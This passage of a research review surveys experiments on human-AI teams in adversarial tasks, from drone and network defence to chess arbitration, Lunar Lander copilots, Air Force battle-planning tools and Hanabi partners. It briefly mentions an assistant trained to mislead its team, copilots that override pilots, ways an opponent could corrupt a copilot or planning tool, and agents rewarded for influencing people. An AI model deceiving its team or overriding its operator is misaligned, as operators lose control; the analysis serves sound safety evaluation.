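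The study's claim about performance needs more caution than its claim about workload. The abstract concludes that human-AI collaboration outperformed both people and fully autonomous agents, but the success rates reported for correction come from agents that learned from 500 winning games with human corrections and then played without people. These agents passed an 80% success rate after 1,000 training games, while agents without demonstrations needed 5,000 or more. The agents trained on corrected games also finished about 10 percentage points ahead.

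Human corrections were good training material, possibly because they led the drones into a wider range of positions than either people or agents explored alone. But the success rate of people and agents during the corrected games is missing, so nobody can calculate how much live supervision changed the team's success rate. Counting the saved demonstrations would not help, because the researchers kept only games that the defenders won.

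The experiments also left out the situation in which a person might have been most useful. The paper justifies human control with the example of a police patrol that an agent mistakes for an intruder but a person could recognise from context. The test games contained no police drones, only one hostile drone on a set course, and stopping it mainly requires fast and accurate interception. Learned agents should be expected to do well at this and people should not, so the results provide little evidence about who should decide whether a drone is hostile.

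### People and agents defending a network

Network defence may have no obvious unit to give each team member. A team could assign each defender some of the computers, or let agents investigate alerts while a person decides which machines to disconnect. Most available experiments compare people and agents doing the same job separately, so they provide only indirect evidence for choosing between these divisions.

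In *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games* (2023), Prebot, Du and Gonzalez studied people defending a simulated network. For *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (Du, Prebot and Gonzalez, 2024), the same researchers built a cognitive agent, a program designed to make decisions as people do. They based it on a theory in which decisions come from memories of similar situations and their outcomes. The agent and human defenders performed the same task against two automated attackers and made similar decisions.

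An agent like this could be a useful surrogate teammate, because people may find it easier to anticipate. But in an adversarial task, a teammate that decides as a person does may fall for the same deceptions, and then it cannot serve as much of a check on the person. The 2024 experiment tested each defender alone. In 2025, Du, Gonzalez and colleagues went on to study people and cognitive agents defending a network together.

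A comparison on a more realistic network gives some idea of which decisions might suit people. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) reports 134 episodes, about 30 per type of defender, against two configurations of an automated attacker. It scored attack damage separately from defence cost, which includes making computers unavailable to their users. One learned agent allowed the least damage but had the highest defence cost. A version of the same agent that disabled fewer machines had the best overall score. Human operators were best at avoiding false alerts.

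This might be a reason to let the agent search for attacks and require a person to approve any disconnection that would affect many users, but that is a guess until somebody tests the combination. The people in the study were good at avoiding false alerts when they ran the whole defence themselves, and they might do worse when approving a stream of recommendations from an agent. The result would depend heavily on how the team settles disagreements between the person and the agent over a single decision.

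A NATO exercise in Estonia came closer to testing a mixed team. Blakely, Billings and colleagues describe it in *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*. In 2022, six teams monitored simulated power grids while trying to achieve their own objectives and stop the others. Half had help from a prototype autonomous agent. The exercise combined people, an agent and human adversaries, which is rare. But with three teams in each group, one unusually good team could easily outweigh the effect of the agent.

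### Language models as commanders

A language model can now fill the role that the human operator had in RoboFlag. *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a two-against-two shooting game in which teams try to occupy a zone for a total of eight seconds. Twice a second, the model chose one of four skills for each of its two agents: moving to the zone, fighting, defending the zone or retreating to recover health. A separate policy for each skill, trained by reinforcement learning, then controlled the agent's movements and shots.

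In 1,000 matches against a team whose members each used a single policy trained on the whole game, the team under the language model won 67.0% and lost 19.2%, with the rest drawn. The losing team was better at fighting, and across all of its matches it killed about two opponents for every death, while the team under the language model killed slightly fewer than one. But the losing team's members did not coordinate well enough to hold the zone, a weakness that command by plan should correct.

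However, some of the advantage may have come from the language model's information about the whole arena, since the agents without a commander saw only their own surroundings. A hand-written set of rules with the same information won 51.5% of its matches against the language model's team and lost 46.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The language model was therefore a workable commander, but a simple program was at least as good in this game.

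People took part only as opponents. Human teams won most of their matches against every design. The language model's team did best against them, winning 25.6% of 90 matches, compared with 13.3% for the hand-written rules and 1.1% for the agents without a commander. The rules had been competitive with the language model when the two played each other, so matches between machines alone may be a poor way to judge a team. Studies in which people command language-model agents against an active opponent still appear to be very rare.

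Hösch and colleagues suggest that switching skills too early may have hurt their team, and that a switch could leave a policy in a situation unlike those in its training. A human commander's orders could do the same. An agent trained to defend a zone from inside it may behave badly if it is ordered to defend the zone while surrounded elsewhere, and an opponent can try to provoke such orders. Tests of these teams should therefore include abrupt changes of plan as well as complete plans carried out from a good starting position.

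A person also could not simply replace the language model, because it makes two decisions a second for two agents, assigning four skills every second, while orders in *Honor of Kings* last 20 seconds. A human commander would have to give broader instructions, such as which agent should hold the zone, and let a machine choose the skills. That machine would then have some of the discretion over orders that the selector has in *Honor of Kings*.

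## Combining human and machine choices on one decision

Even when a team has divided its work, a person and an agent may disagree on a decision. For example, a network-defence agent may recommend disconnecting a server while the operator thinks the alert is false. The team can treat the agent's choice as advice and let the person decide, blend the two choices into one action, or use arbitration, in which a rule or a trained model picks between them.

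Advice protects the team only if the person has time to check it and knows enough to reject it. Blending is fast enough for steering and flying, but the person may not know which part of an action was their own. Arbitration takes none of the person's time, but it requires an arbiter that can identify the better choice, and an opponent can study the arbiter too.

### How much an arbiter can gain

Suppose a person and an agent each make the right choice in 70% of decisions. An ideal arbiter picks the right choice whenever either has made it, so it fails only when both are wrong. The best possible result therefore depends on how often both are wrong on the same decision.

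| Overlap between errors | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70% | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| What chance would produce | 49% | 42% | 9% | 91% |
| None | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

In the middle row the errors are independent, so both players are wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of decisions. Tossing a coin to settle disagreements would give 70% accuracy in every row. An arbiter that settles three-quarters of disagreements correctly would reach 49% + (0.75 × 42%) = 80.5% in the middle row.

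The same arbiter could reduce accuracy in a less equal team. If the agent is right 90% of the time, the person is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, then both are right in 63% of decisions, only the agent in 27% and only the person in 7%. An arbiter that resolves three-quarters of the disagreements correctly would bring the team to 63 + (0.75 × 34) = 88.5%, below the agent's 90% alone. It would have to resolve more than 79% of them correctly to improve on the agent. An ideal arbiter would reach 97% accuracy overall.

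These percentages would not hold against an opponent who looks for situations where both players go wrong or the arbiter backs the wrong one. False data that reaches both players also makes their errors overlap more.

### Arbitration between two chess players

Between 2005 and 2008, organisers held eight "freestyle" chess tournaments that allowed people to play with the help of a program. Human-program pairs, known as centaurs, consistently took first place, although the programs were already stronger than any human player. Centaur players said part of their success came from knowing where the program was weak.

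Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, simulated such a team in chess. Maia, a network trained only on human games, stood in for the person and played at the level of a strong amateur. Its partner, Leela, was trained entirely through self-play. The team played against Stockfish, a conventional engine. When Maia and Leela recommended the same move, the team played it. When they disagreed, an arbiter called the manager chose between their moves.

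To train a manager, the researchers recorded disagreements between Maia and Leela during practice games. They played out the rest of each game twice, once from Maia's move and once from Leela's, with the current manager settling any later disagreements. They then trained the next manager on the results, which showed whose move had worked out better for this team. The manager's input included the board but not the two recommended moves, so it had to learn which player suited a position rather than judge the moves themselves.

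The researchers tested each arrangement in 1,000 games, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

| Who made the choices | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Team with a strong chess engine as manager | Up to 0.501 |
| Team with the trained manager | 0.544 |
| Team with an "oracle" manager | 0.799 |

The trained manager's team gain was 0.544 − 0.400 = 0.144, or about 14 points per 100 games. The oracle simulated how the game would continue after each move, using the opponent's exact policy. No real team knows that policy, so the oracle's score indicates how much the two players could offer each other and is not a realistic target.

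The strong engine would have scored 0.942 playing for itself, but it was a mediocre manager of Maia and Leela. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that its strength was the problem, because it evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, although Maia and Leela would. A human commander could make the same mistake by choosing a plan that only a better team could carry out.

A team gains from arbitration only if the weaker player is better in some positions and the arbiter recognises those positions. The researchers tested this by pairing Maia with three stronger versions of Leela, against stronger opponents. In the team whose players were closest in strength, the trained manager improved slightly on Leela alone, and the engine manager did better still. Neither manager produced a gain in the other two teams. The oracle still gained considerably there by choosing Maia at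 a few important moments. Such moments are hard to learn to recognise because the training games contain so few of them.

A network may also recognise positions that are impossible to describe to an operator. The researchers compared the positions in which the trained manager preferred each player, using features such as the number of pieces, the moves available and the king's freedom. No single feature separated the two groups well. A simple manager trained on a weighted sum of the features chose the same player every time. A deep network given the same features produced a gain, with a score of 0.47, but people can't easily inspect that kind of rule before relying on it.

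The study used a model, Maia, in place of a human player, and Maia matches the moves of real players only a little over half the time. It shares some human biases, such as a preference for captures and checks, but it does not get tired or lose interest after the manager overrules it. Each manager was also fitted to particular partners and a particular opponent, so the results do not show how well it would work with a new teammate.

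Stockfish did not adapt to the team either. An opponent that learned the manager's habits could steer the game towards positions in which the manager trusts the wrong player. It could also set traps that fool both players, because the manager cannot intervene when they agree. A team that uses arbitration for dangerous actions therefore needs a separate check on actions that both members support.

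### Blended control and the copilot experiments

Arbitration chooses one complete move, but flying involves many small corrections, and a person may choose the right direction but the wrong engine setting. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a "copilot" for this kind of task. They tested it in Lunar Lander, a game in which the pilot has to land a spacecraft between two flags. Only the person can see the flags, so the copilot has to infer the landing site from the person's commands.

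Six actions are available at each moment: steering left, right or neither way, with the main engine on or off. The copilot estimates the value of each, discards those that are too poor, and takes the remaining action closest to the person's input. If V(a) is the value of action a minus the value of the worst action, then a is acceptable when

V(a) ≥ (1 − α) × V(best action)

The tolerance setting, α, ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, only the best action is acceptable, so the copilot flies and uses the person's input just to infer the destination. At 1, every action is acceptable, so the copilot always carries out the person's command.

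Suppose α is 0.6, the worst action has a value of 0, and the best action, firing the engine without steering, has a value of 10. The cutoff is then 4. The person steers left with the engine off, which is worth 3 and so falls below the cutoff. Steering left with the engine on is worth 6 and keeps half of the person's command. Every other action with the engine off is worth less than 4, so the copilot steers left and fires the engine.

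Twelve people played 30 games alone and 30 with the copilot, in an order that varied between participants. Reddy and colleagues had strengthened the spacecraft's legs because the standard game was too hard for people. Every participant landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the copilot than alone. Every human-copilot team also landed successfully more often than the copilot did alone, but crashed more often.

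Tests with simulated pilots give a sense of the trade-off. One of these pilots flew well but was slow to change its actions.

| Who flew | Successful landings | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Slow pilot alone | 15% | 75% |
| Copilot alone | 3% | 16% |
| Slow pilot with copilot | 29% | 19% |

Most of the copilot's solo flights ended in neither a successful landing nor a crash. Adding the pilot raised the success rate by about 26 percentage points and the crash rate by 3. If a successful landing earns one point, the team is a better choice than the copilot alone unless a crash loses about nine points or more.

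Four people also flew a real drone and had to land it on a pad with its camera facing a chosen object. The teams again had more successes and more crashes than the copilot alone, although "crash" here included any landing outside the pad. The copilot had full control when the person pressed no keys, and the person had full control (α = 1) when they did, so the two took turns and the copilot did not correct the person's commands. Reddy and colleagues call the evidence from such a small group mainly anecdotal.

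A copilot may also work well only with the kind of pilot it trained with. One simulated pilot signalled the direction of the landing site but never used the main engine. It succeeded in 46% of games with a copilot trained with the same kind of pilot, and in none with a copilot trained with the slow pilot.

The right value of α varies with the pilot and the moment, so later researchers have tried to avoid a fixed setting. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a copilot that replaces the person's action only if its own has a higher estimated value for every possible goal. It would correct a dangerous tilt, which is bad wherever the pilot wants to land, but allow a drift to the left if one possible landing site is on the left. This rule is closer to arbitration than to blending. Eight people flew Lunar Lander better with this copilot than alone or with a constantly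 active one, and reported a greater sense of control.

McMahan and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, the system does at least as well as a near-perfect pilot alone, and at least as well as the copilot when the pilot is very poor. The proof relies on estimates of each action's value, which in practice were poor in unfamiliar states unless training began from many different starting positions. "Every possible goal" covers only the goals in the designers' model. If those goals all involve landing at a site, the copilot could overrule a pilot who was deliberately ditching the aircraft away from a crowd.

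Neither set of copilot experiments included an adversary, but the designs suggest several possible attacks. Reddy and colleagues' copilot learns the destination only from the person, so if an opponent deceives the person about where to land, the copilot will help the person reach the wrong place. An opponent could also falsify the copilot's sensor readings to make a sound command look unacceptable, and the aircraft would then not respond properly to the person. The copilot treats silence as permission to take full control, so if an opponent blocked the person's commands, it would fly without any information about the destination.

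The tolerance rule has another weakness, because its cutoff depends on the worst available action. If an opponent makes one action in the example above disastrous, with a value of −90, the range from worst to best grows from 10 to 100 and the cutoff falls from 4 to −50. The copilot would then accept a command worth −40. It thus tolerates larger errors in more dangerous situations, which is the opposite of what most operators would want. A shield or a fixed minimum value could prevent this, provided that a safe action remains available. Commands to halt should bypass the calculation, because an agent should not be free to decline them.

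### Strategic advice in StarCraft II

Letting the person decide avoids some of these problems, but only when there is time to discuss the decision. In *Adaptive Command*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) let players consult a language model by voice during StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game about building bases and commanding armies. A player might ask how to counter heavily armoured units, and the model would suggest a mix of troops. If the player approved, hand-written rules carried out the new strategy. The player could control units directly throughout.

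Twelve people each played three games with the system and three without it against the game's built-in opponent.

| Players | Won without advice | Won with advice | Helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four novices | 0% | 42% | 4.7 |
| Four intermediate players | 58% | 75% | 4.2 |
| Four experts | 100% | 100% | 3.1 |

Each win rate comes from only 12 games. The novices went from no wins to five. The intermediate players went from seven to nine, a difference that could easily be luck. The experts won every game either way, so the opponent was too weak to show whether the advice helped or hindered them. Experts also gave the system its lowest helpfulness ratings, and the researchers judged that it followed experts' instructions less accurately than other players'.

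It is unclear how much of the novices' improvement came from better decisions. The system also carried out strategies for them, and the researchers did not test it without a player. An earlier project on the same platform produced language models that, on their own, played about as well as mid-level human players. The novices may therefore have won because the system did much of the playing, and it is unknown how much better the team played than the system would have alone, if at all.

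Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, identify the same problem in research on chess. They mapped 84 studies, counting different versions of the same work as one, and found that human-AI collaboration had received comparatively little attention. They also warn that evidence that people play better with a machine does not show that the pair plays better than its stronger member alone.

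Ma and colleagues measured wins, helpfulness and how accurately the system followed instructions, but not whether players could spot bad advice. The built-in opponent did not try to make the system give bad advice, and the system was meant to help, unlike the trivia assistant that Musaffar and colleagues trained to mislead its team. The forecasts in the attack-graph game suggest that even sound advice may not change much.

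### Machine-generated battle plans in the DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested machine advice with serving personnel in a series of events called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each event, software teams spend about two weeks building tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces. The battle managers then use the tools in a simulated conflict. Most of the published figures come from officers who run the programme, and the Air Force has not named the companies involved.

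Speed and quality have to be assessed separately in these results, because a tool can save a lot of time and still produce plans that would fail.

| Experiment | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Teams with tools decided seven times faster | Machine errors on par with human errors |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Machine recommendations came 16 times faster | Error rates similar; about 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid |
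| DASH 3, September 2025 | Under 1 minute for machines, about 19 minutes for people | 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, and 48% of people's |
| MASH, May 2026 | One crew did five or six tasks in roughly the time it had needed for one | No figure published |

In DASH 1, the tools helped battle managers work out which actions were possible and permissible against a target or other object. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the tools also generated three times as many valid solutions as people did alone. The battle managers always worked without the tools first and then faced similar scenarios with them, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

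DASH 2 was about choosing a weapon for each target. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem. At three minutes per problem, a person would have 0.6 seconds for each solution, too little time to check them all. The tools ranked their suggestions, so the most useful measure would be the share of the top few that were usable, but the Air Force has not published it.

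The errors were also subtle, according to Maj. Gen. Robert Claude in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). One example was failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. He said the machines produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. That is roughly 400 times as many plans per minute, a different measure from Ohlund's sixteenfold figure. Neither figure includes the time a person would need to find a subtle error.

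Planners in DASH 3 had to produce whole courses of action, such as a route for a bomber plus the refuelling and electronic support it would need. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the figures of 97% and 48%, which compare the best of several tools with people working alone. The article gives no results for the other tools.

Ohlund added caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately stressed the human planners and given them problems outside their normal training, with about 20 pages of new material to absorb. The company behind the best tool had reworked all that material by hand so that its software could use it. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

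The machines' plans were still much better, and a tired planner with unfamiliar data may not reliably improve on a good tool's plan. But the comparison did not measure how well people and machines plan together. Evaluators would need to know how many plans were usable after people had chosen among the machine's suggestions and changed them, and how often people rejected a good plan or approved a bad one. A planner whose own plans are viable only half the time may not judge the machine's plans reliably.

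Later experiments have not filled this gap. For MASH, the organisers linked three tools built by different companies. The first identified objects, the second matched forces to them and the third produced courses of action. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis of the data was still under way. Linking tools can compound errors. If each tool were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the operator might see only the finished plan. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a more recent DASH event, in which the rules of engagement changed during play, but gives no figures for speed or quality.

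The DASH scenarios had an enemy side, but none of these accounts describes an opponent that studied the tools or fed them false data. Such an opponent could overwhelm the battle managers with urgent problems, or learn which plans a tool usually ranks first and prepare for them. A fairer test of the advice would let an opponent respond to the plans, then measure how many still worked and how many of the failed plans people had caught in time.

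## Training agents to work with people

Agents keep the habits they learned in training, however their team divides decisions and settles disagreements. An agent trained only by self-play has only had partners that respond as it would. Such partners can develop private conventions, ways of coordinating that outsiders have no reason to know. They then play well together, but either one may be nearly useless when paired with a person.

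### How self-play produces private conventions

Suppose two teammates are attacking a base with a north gate and a south gate. Neither can get in alone, so they score 10 points if they go to the same gate and nothing if they split up. A player can also wait to see where its partner goes and then follow, but the delay reduces the score by 2 points. If both players wait, the defenders bring reinforcements and the attack fails.

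| Agent's habit | Partner goes north | Partner goes south | Partner waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go north | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Go south | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Wait and follow | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Self-play may settle on north or south, depending on chance events early in training. It will not settle on waiting, since two copies that wait score nothing. An agent from a "north" run and one from a "south" run each score 10 with their own copies and 0 with each other. With a person who chooses each gate half the time, either agent averages 5, while an agent that waited would average 8. Always going to the same gate beats waiting only if the person chooses that gate more than 80% of the time.

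The card game Hanabi provides a measure of this problem. In the two-player version, the players build five piles of cards in order. Each sees the other's cards but not their own, and they can communicate only through a limited supply of hints about colour or number. The best possible score is 25. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) collected published scores for many agents, including these four learned ones.

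| Learned agent | With a copy of itself | With unfamiliar agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACHA | 22.7 | 1.0 | No figure |
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | No figure |
| SAD+AUX | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The tests behind these scores varied, so small differences mean little, but that variation is unlikely to explain a fall from 24 to 3. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) had already found that learned agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero together. SAD+AUX did well with unfamiliar agents but badly with people, so good scores with unfamiliar agents don't guarantee good scores with people. For comparison, pairs of people on one online platform average 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021).

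Some conventions are much harder to notice than a preference for one gate. Certain versions of Other-Play, an agent designed to avoid private conventions, use a hint about colour to tell the partner to discard the fifth card. A person would have to watch many games to work this out.

Agents trained together can still fail with new partners. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents on a version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, in which each pair must make one of three salads without discussing which. The agents succeeded every time with their training partners but 18.75% of the time with partners from other training runs. Agents that had learned to make the same salad often failed together too, so something other than the choice of recipe must have caused those failures.

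In an adversarial task, a private convention can also mislead the operator. The operator may override a sensible move because it looks like an error, or get used to odd moves and overlook a real error.

### Surrogate teammates and varied partners

Training agents with people would be the most direct remedy, but enough people are rarely available, so researchers use surrogate teammates, such as the policies cloned from human play in TanksWorld. This approach assumes that the surrogate responds to the agent as a person would. Recordings of people playing together cannot fully test that assumption, because they don't show how people change their play when their teammate is an unfamiliar machine. The agent may also learn to depend on the surrogate's mistakes.

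Another remedy is to train with a varied population of partners, in the hope that any person will resemble some of them. In the gate example, if half the partners went north and half went south, the agent would learn to wait. But Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, found that most agents trained with rule-based partners played well only with those partners. Training with one particular partner produced a much more general policy, so the choice of partners can matter more than their number.

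Training an agent with varied partners also does not guarantee that it pays attention to the partner it has. Biswas and colleagues point out that it may learn a compromise that works tolerably with everyone and ignore their differences.

### Capture the flag in Quake III

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known example of population training. DeepMind trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of the shooting game *Quake III Arena*. Each agent controlled one player and saw the game as an image from that player's viewpoint. The agents trained in two-against-two matches, on maps that changed every game, with teammates and opponents of similar skill drawn from the population.

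A win or loss after five minutes gives an agent little information about which of its thousands of actions helped. Each agent therefore had its own internal rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as capturing a flag or tagging an opponent (which sends the opponent back to base). When an agent fell far enough behind another, it copied the better agent's policy and internal rewards. Small random changes to the copied rewards let the population try new ones. The agents learned from their internal rewards, and the copying favoured rewards that led to wins.

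Forty people with experience of such games then played in a tournament that mixed them with agents, both as teammates and as opponents. They did not know which players were agents and could not talk to one another. Teams of two people captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. A person and an agent together had a 5% chance of beating two agents, and two people never beat two agents in the tournament.

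The agents could evidently play with strangers, but the team gain was not positive. Two equally matched pairs of agents should win equally often, so a team lost most of its expected wins when a person replaced one of its agents. As in *Honor of Kings*, people were worse than the agents at controlling a single character.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) found that participants playing capture the flag rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. This might be partly because they enjoyed having a strong teammate. Unlike Hanabi, capture the flag also lets a player contribute without understanding a partner's every move.

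The agents reacted faster than people and hit their targets 80% of the time, compared with 48% for people. To find out how much their speed mattered, the researchers trained new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, a delay comparable to human reaction times. Strong human players still won only 21% of games against these agents.

Variety in training did not remove every weakness. Two professional game testers practised against a fixed pair of the original agents on one complicated map. After six hours, they could win consistently by charting the agents' preferred routes and coordinating by voice to avoid them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games. The testers had learned the agents' habits on one map and could not apply that knowledge to others. A team that defends the same site every day is therefore more vulnerable than one whose site changes.

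### Adapting to a partner during play

An agent can also try to identify its partner's style during a game. Ni, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Agent Architecture for Real-time Human-Agent Teaming*, tested this in Team Space Fortress, a game in which two spaceships attack a fortress that shoots back. One ship acts as bait. The fortress is vulnerable while it fires at the bait, so that is when the other ship, the shooter, tries to destroy it.

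The researchers built a library of nine bait policies and seven shooter policies, some learned and some hand-written, and recorded how every combination performed. During play, the adaptive agent compares the person's recent actions with those that each policy in the library would probably have taken. It then switches to the policy that performed best with the closest match.

Suppose a person's play most resembles the third bait policy. The agent then uses the sixth shooter policy, the best partner for that bait policy. Together they destroyed 8.2 fortresses a minute. If the person starts to play more like the eighth bait policy, the agent switches to the third shooter policy, which destroyed 5.4 fortresses a minute with that bait policy, compared with 3.0 for the sixth. This works only if the person resembles a bait policy in the library and would do well with the same partners.

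The second assumption received some support. In games with real people and fixed agents, teams did better when the person's play was closer to the best match for their agent. But in a pilot with 47 usable sets of human results, adaptive agents did only slightly better than fixed ones, and the difference could have been due to chance.

The agent considered periods of play up to about 27 seconds long, and longer periods tended to give better results. A period that long could be too slow against an opponent that forces the person to change tactics every few seconds. The experiment could not test this because the fortress followed a fixed script.

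People also adapt to the agent. In the gate example, an agent that has learned to wait will fail beside a person who has learned to wait for it. Biswas and colleagues' method, nested training, deals with this by training agents in levels:

1. At level 0, each hand-designed partner sticks to one recipe.
2. At level 1, agents train with several level-0 partners and learn to adapt to whichever one they meet.
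3. At level 2, the agent that will work with people trains with the level-1 agents, which no longer learn but still adapt during play.

Partners at each level stay frozen while the next level trains, so the two sides cannot develop a private signal together. Biswas and colleagues proved that no such signals can emerge if the level-0 partners have none and each new agent learns to play perfectly with every partner in its training set. Real training only approximates perfect play, so the theorem gives a reason to expect the method to help but does not guarantee that it will prevent private signals.

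Level-1 agents usually waited for their partner to choose a recipe. Level-2 agents learned that such partners would wait, and chose first in 79.6% of episodes. When they did, the partner adopted their recipe 84% of the time.

Twenty-five people then played with the level-2 agent and with an agent trained by PACE, an existing method for identifying and adapting to partners. Teams delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes with the level-2 agent and 52.0% with the PACE agent. Participants reported less time pressure with the level-2 agent and rated it more adaptive.

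The human experiment does not isolate the effect of the levels, because the two agents differed in design as well as training. In simulation, nested training raised PACE's success rate with unfamiliar adaptive partners from 56% to 83%, about the same as the new agent's 82%. This is good evidence that the training order matters, but it comes only from a cooking game with no opponent.

### Rewarding what the agent adds to the person's success

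The Tencent group behind the order-selecting agents in *Honor of Kings* later trained agents to help people achieve their own goals. For *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 30 players what they wanted from a match. Besides winning, the most popular goals were a high "most valuable player" (MVP) score, taking part in team fights, spectacular multiple kills and collecting resources. More players chose the MVP score than winning.

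The researchers first tried adding rewards for these goals directly to the agents' reward for winning. An agent could then be rewarded for things the person would have done anyway. In simulation, the agents followed their human-like partner for the whole match, and the win rate fell so far that the researchers did not test these agents with people.

Their solution, reinforcement learning from human gain, begins with a baseline. A network estimates how much reward the person would earn from a given situation with the original agents as teammates. The gain from an agent's action is then

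gain = person's expected reward after the action − baseline

This is separate from the team gain. Training combines the person's gain with the agent's original objective:

training signal = A + α × (gain − average positive gain)

Here A is how much better the action is for winning than the agent's usual play. Subtracting the average positive gain favours actions that help the person more than helpful actions usually do. Gao and colleagues set α, the weight on helping the person, to 2.

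Suppose the person would earn 3 points without an agent escorting them and 5 with one, a gain of 2. If helpful actions in such situations add 1.5 on average, escorting adds 0.5 more than average, which becomes 1 when multiplied by the weight of 2. If escorting also has an A of −0.4, because the agent gives up a chance to attack a tower, the total is 0.6, so training makes escorting more likely. An agent that only follows the person, who still earns 3 points, has a gain of 0 and gets no credit.

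During training, a surrogate teammate took the place of the human player. The surrogate was a network that had learned from human games to play at the level of the top 1%. It played in half the training matches, and the other half had only agents, to preserve their ability to win. In the final test, each of the 30 players joined a team of four agents against a fixed team of four learned agents and the surrogate.

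| Result | Top 1%, original agents | Top 1%, human-gain agents | Top 30%, original agents | Top 30%, human-gain agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.1 |
| Multiple kills | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 46% | 58% | 41% | 59% |
| Resources | 5.3 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.8 |

With the new agents, players in the top 30% did better on all four personal goals than players in the top 1% did with the original agents. This suggests that training with a surrogate can be useful even if the surrogate doesn't match a person's skill. Participants also preferred the new agents overall.

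The stronger players' win rate was 5.3 percentage points lower with the new agents, and the other players' was 4 points lower. Each player had 20 matches, so if half were with each kind of agent, the stronger players won 78 of 150 matches with the original agents and 70 of 150 with the new ones. A difference of eight wins could easily be due to chance. But the win rate also fell slightly in simulation, where each kind of agent played 10,000 games, so the new agents probably do reduce it.

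In simulation, the researchers could reduce the downside by having agents help the person only when the team seemed likely to win. That would suit a game, but a military or security operator may need help most when the team is losing.

The method's safety also depends on the goals that designers choose. Gao and colleagues rewarded agents for helping the person get kills, which could make a reckless person more effective in a contest where bystanders are present. Designers could instead reward agents for helping the operator prevent harm, for example by providing a clear view of neutral vehicles or enough time to veto a shot. Gao and colleagues did not test goals of this kind.

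### When people dislike an agent that scores well

Siu and colleagues compared Other-Play with SmartBot, a strong rule-based agent, in games of Hanabi with 29 people. Each person played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. The researchers expected Other-Play to score higher and be the more popular partner.

Scores did not differ significantly between the agents, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. Experienced players were especially critical of Other-Play, while novices rated the two agents about equally.

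Three players scored 24 out of 25 in at least one game with Other-Play, yet all three stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had totalled 70 points over three games with Other-Play and only 35 with SmartBot.

Players' comments suggest why. After Other-Play ignored several hints, one complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up working with it. Low workload scores in a safety test can therefore be misleading, since an operator who has stopped engaging with an agent may report low effort and is unlikely to catch its mistakes.

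Hanabi has no adversary, so the study could not test whether a predictable agent would remain the better partner under attack. SmartBot's predictability helps its teammate, but in a contest it might also help the opponent. A team may need agents that make their intentions clear to the operator but not to the opponent, perhaps by displaying their plans on the operator's screen.

Designers could avoid some of this dislike if they could predict it before people played with an agent. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) measured agents' task performance and other properties without human players, then looked for correlations with people's preferences in a Hanabi experiment with 241 participants.

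Researchers also have better ways to measure such opinions. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) developed questionnaires that measure how cooperative a partner seems, but not how much people rely on it. It used data from 409 people, 94 of whom played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent.

### Agents that learn to influence people

The level-2 agents in nested training changed what their partners did, although they were not rewarded specifically for influence. Sheng and Paleja (2026) reward influence directly in *Beyond Partner Diversity*. They first train a pool of teams with an extra reward for actions that make a teammate more likely to respond in a way that looks useful.

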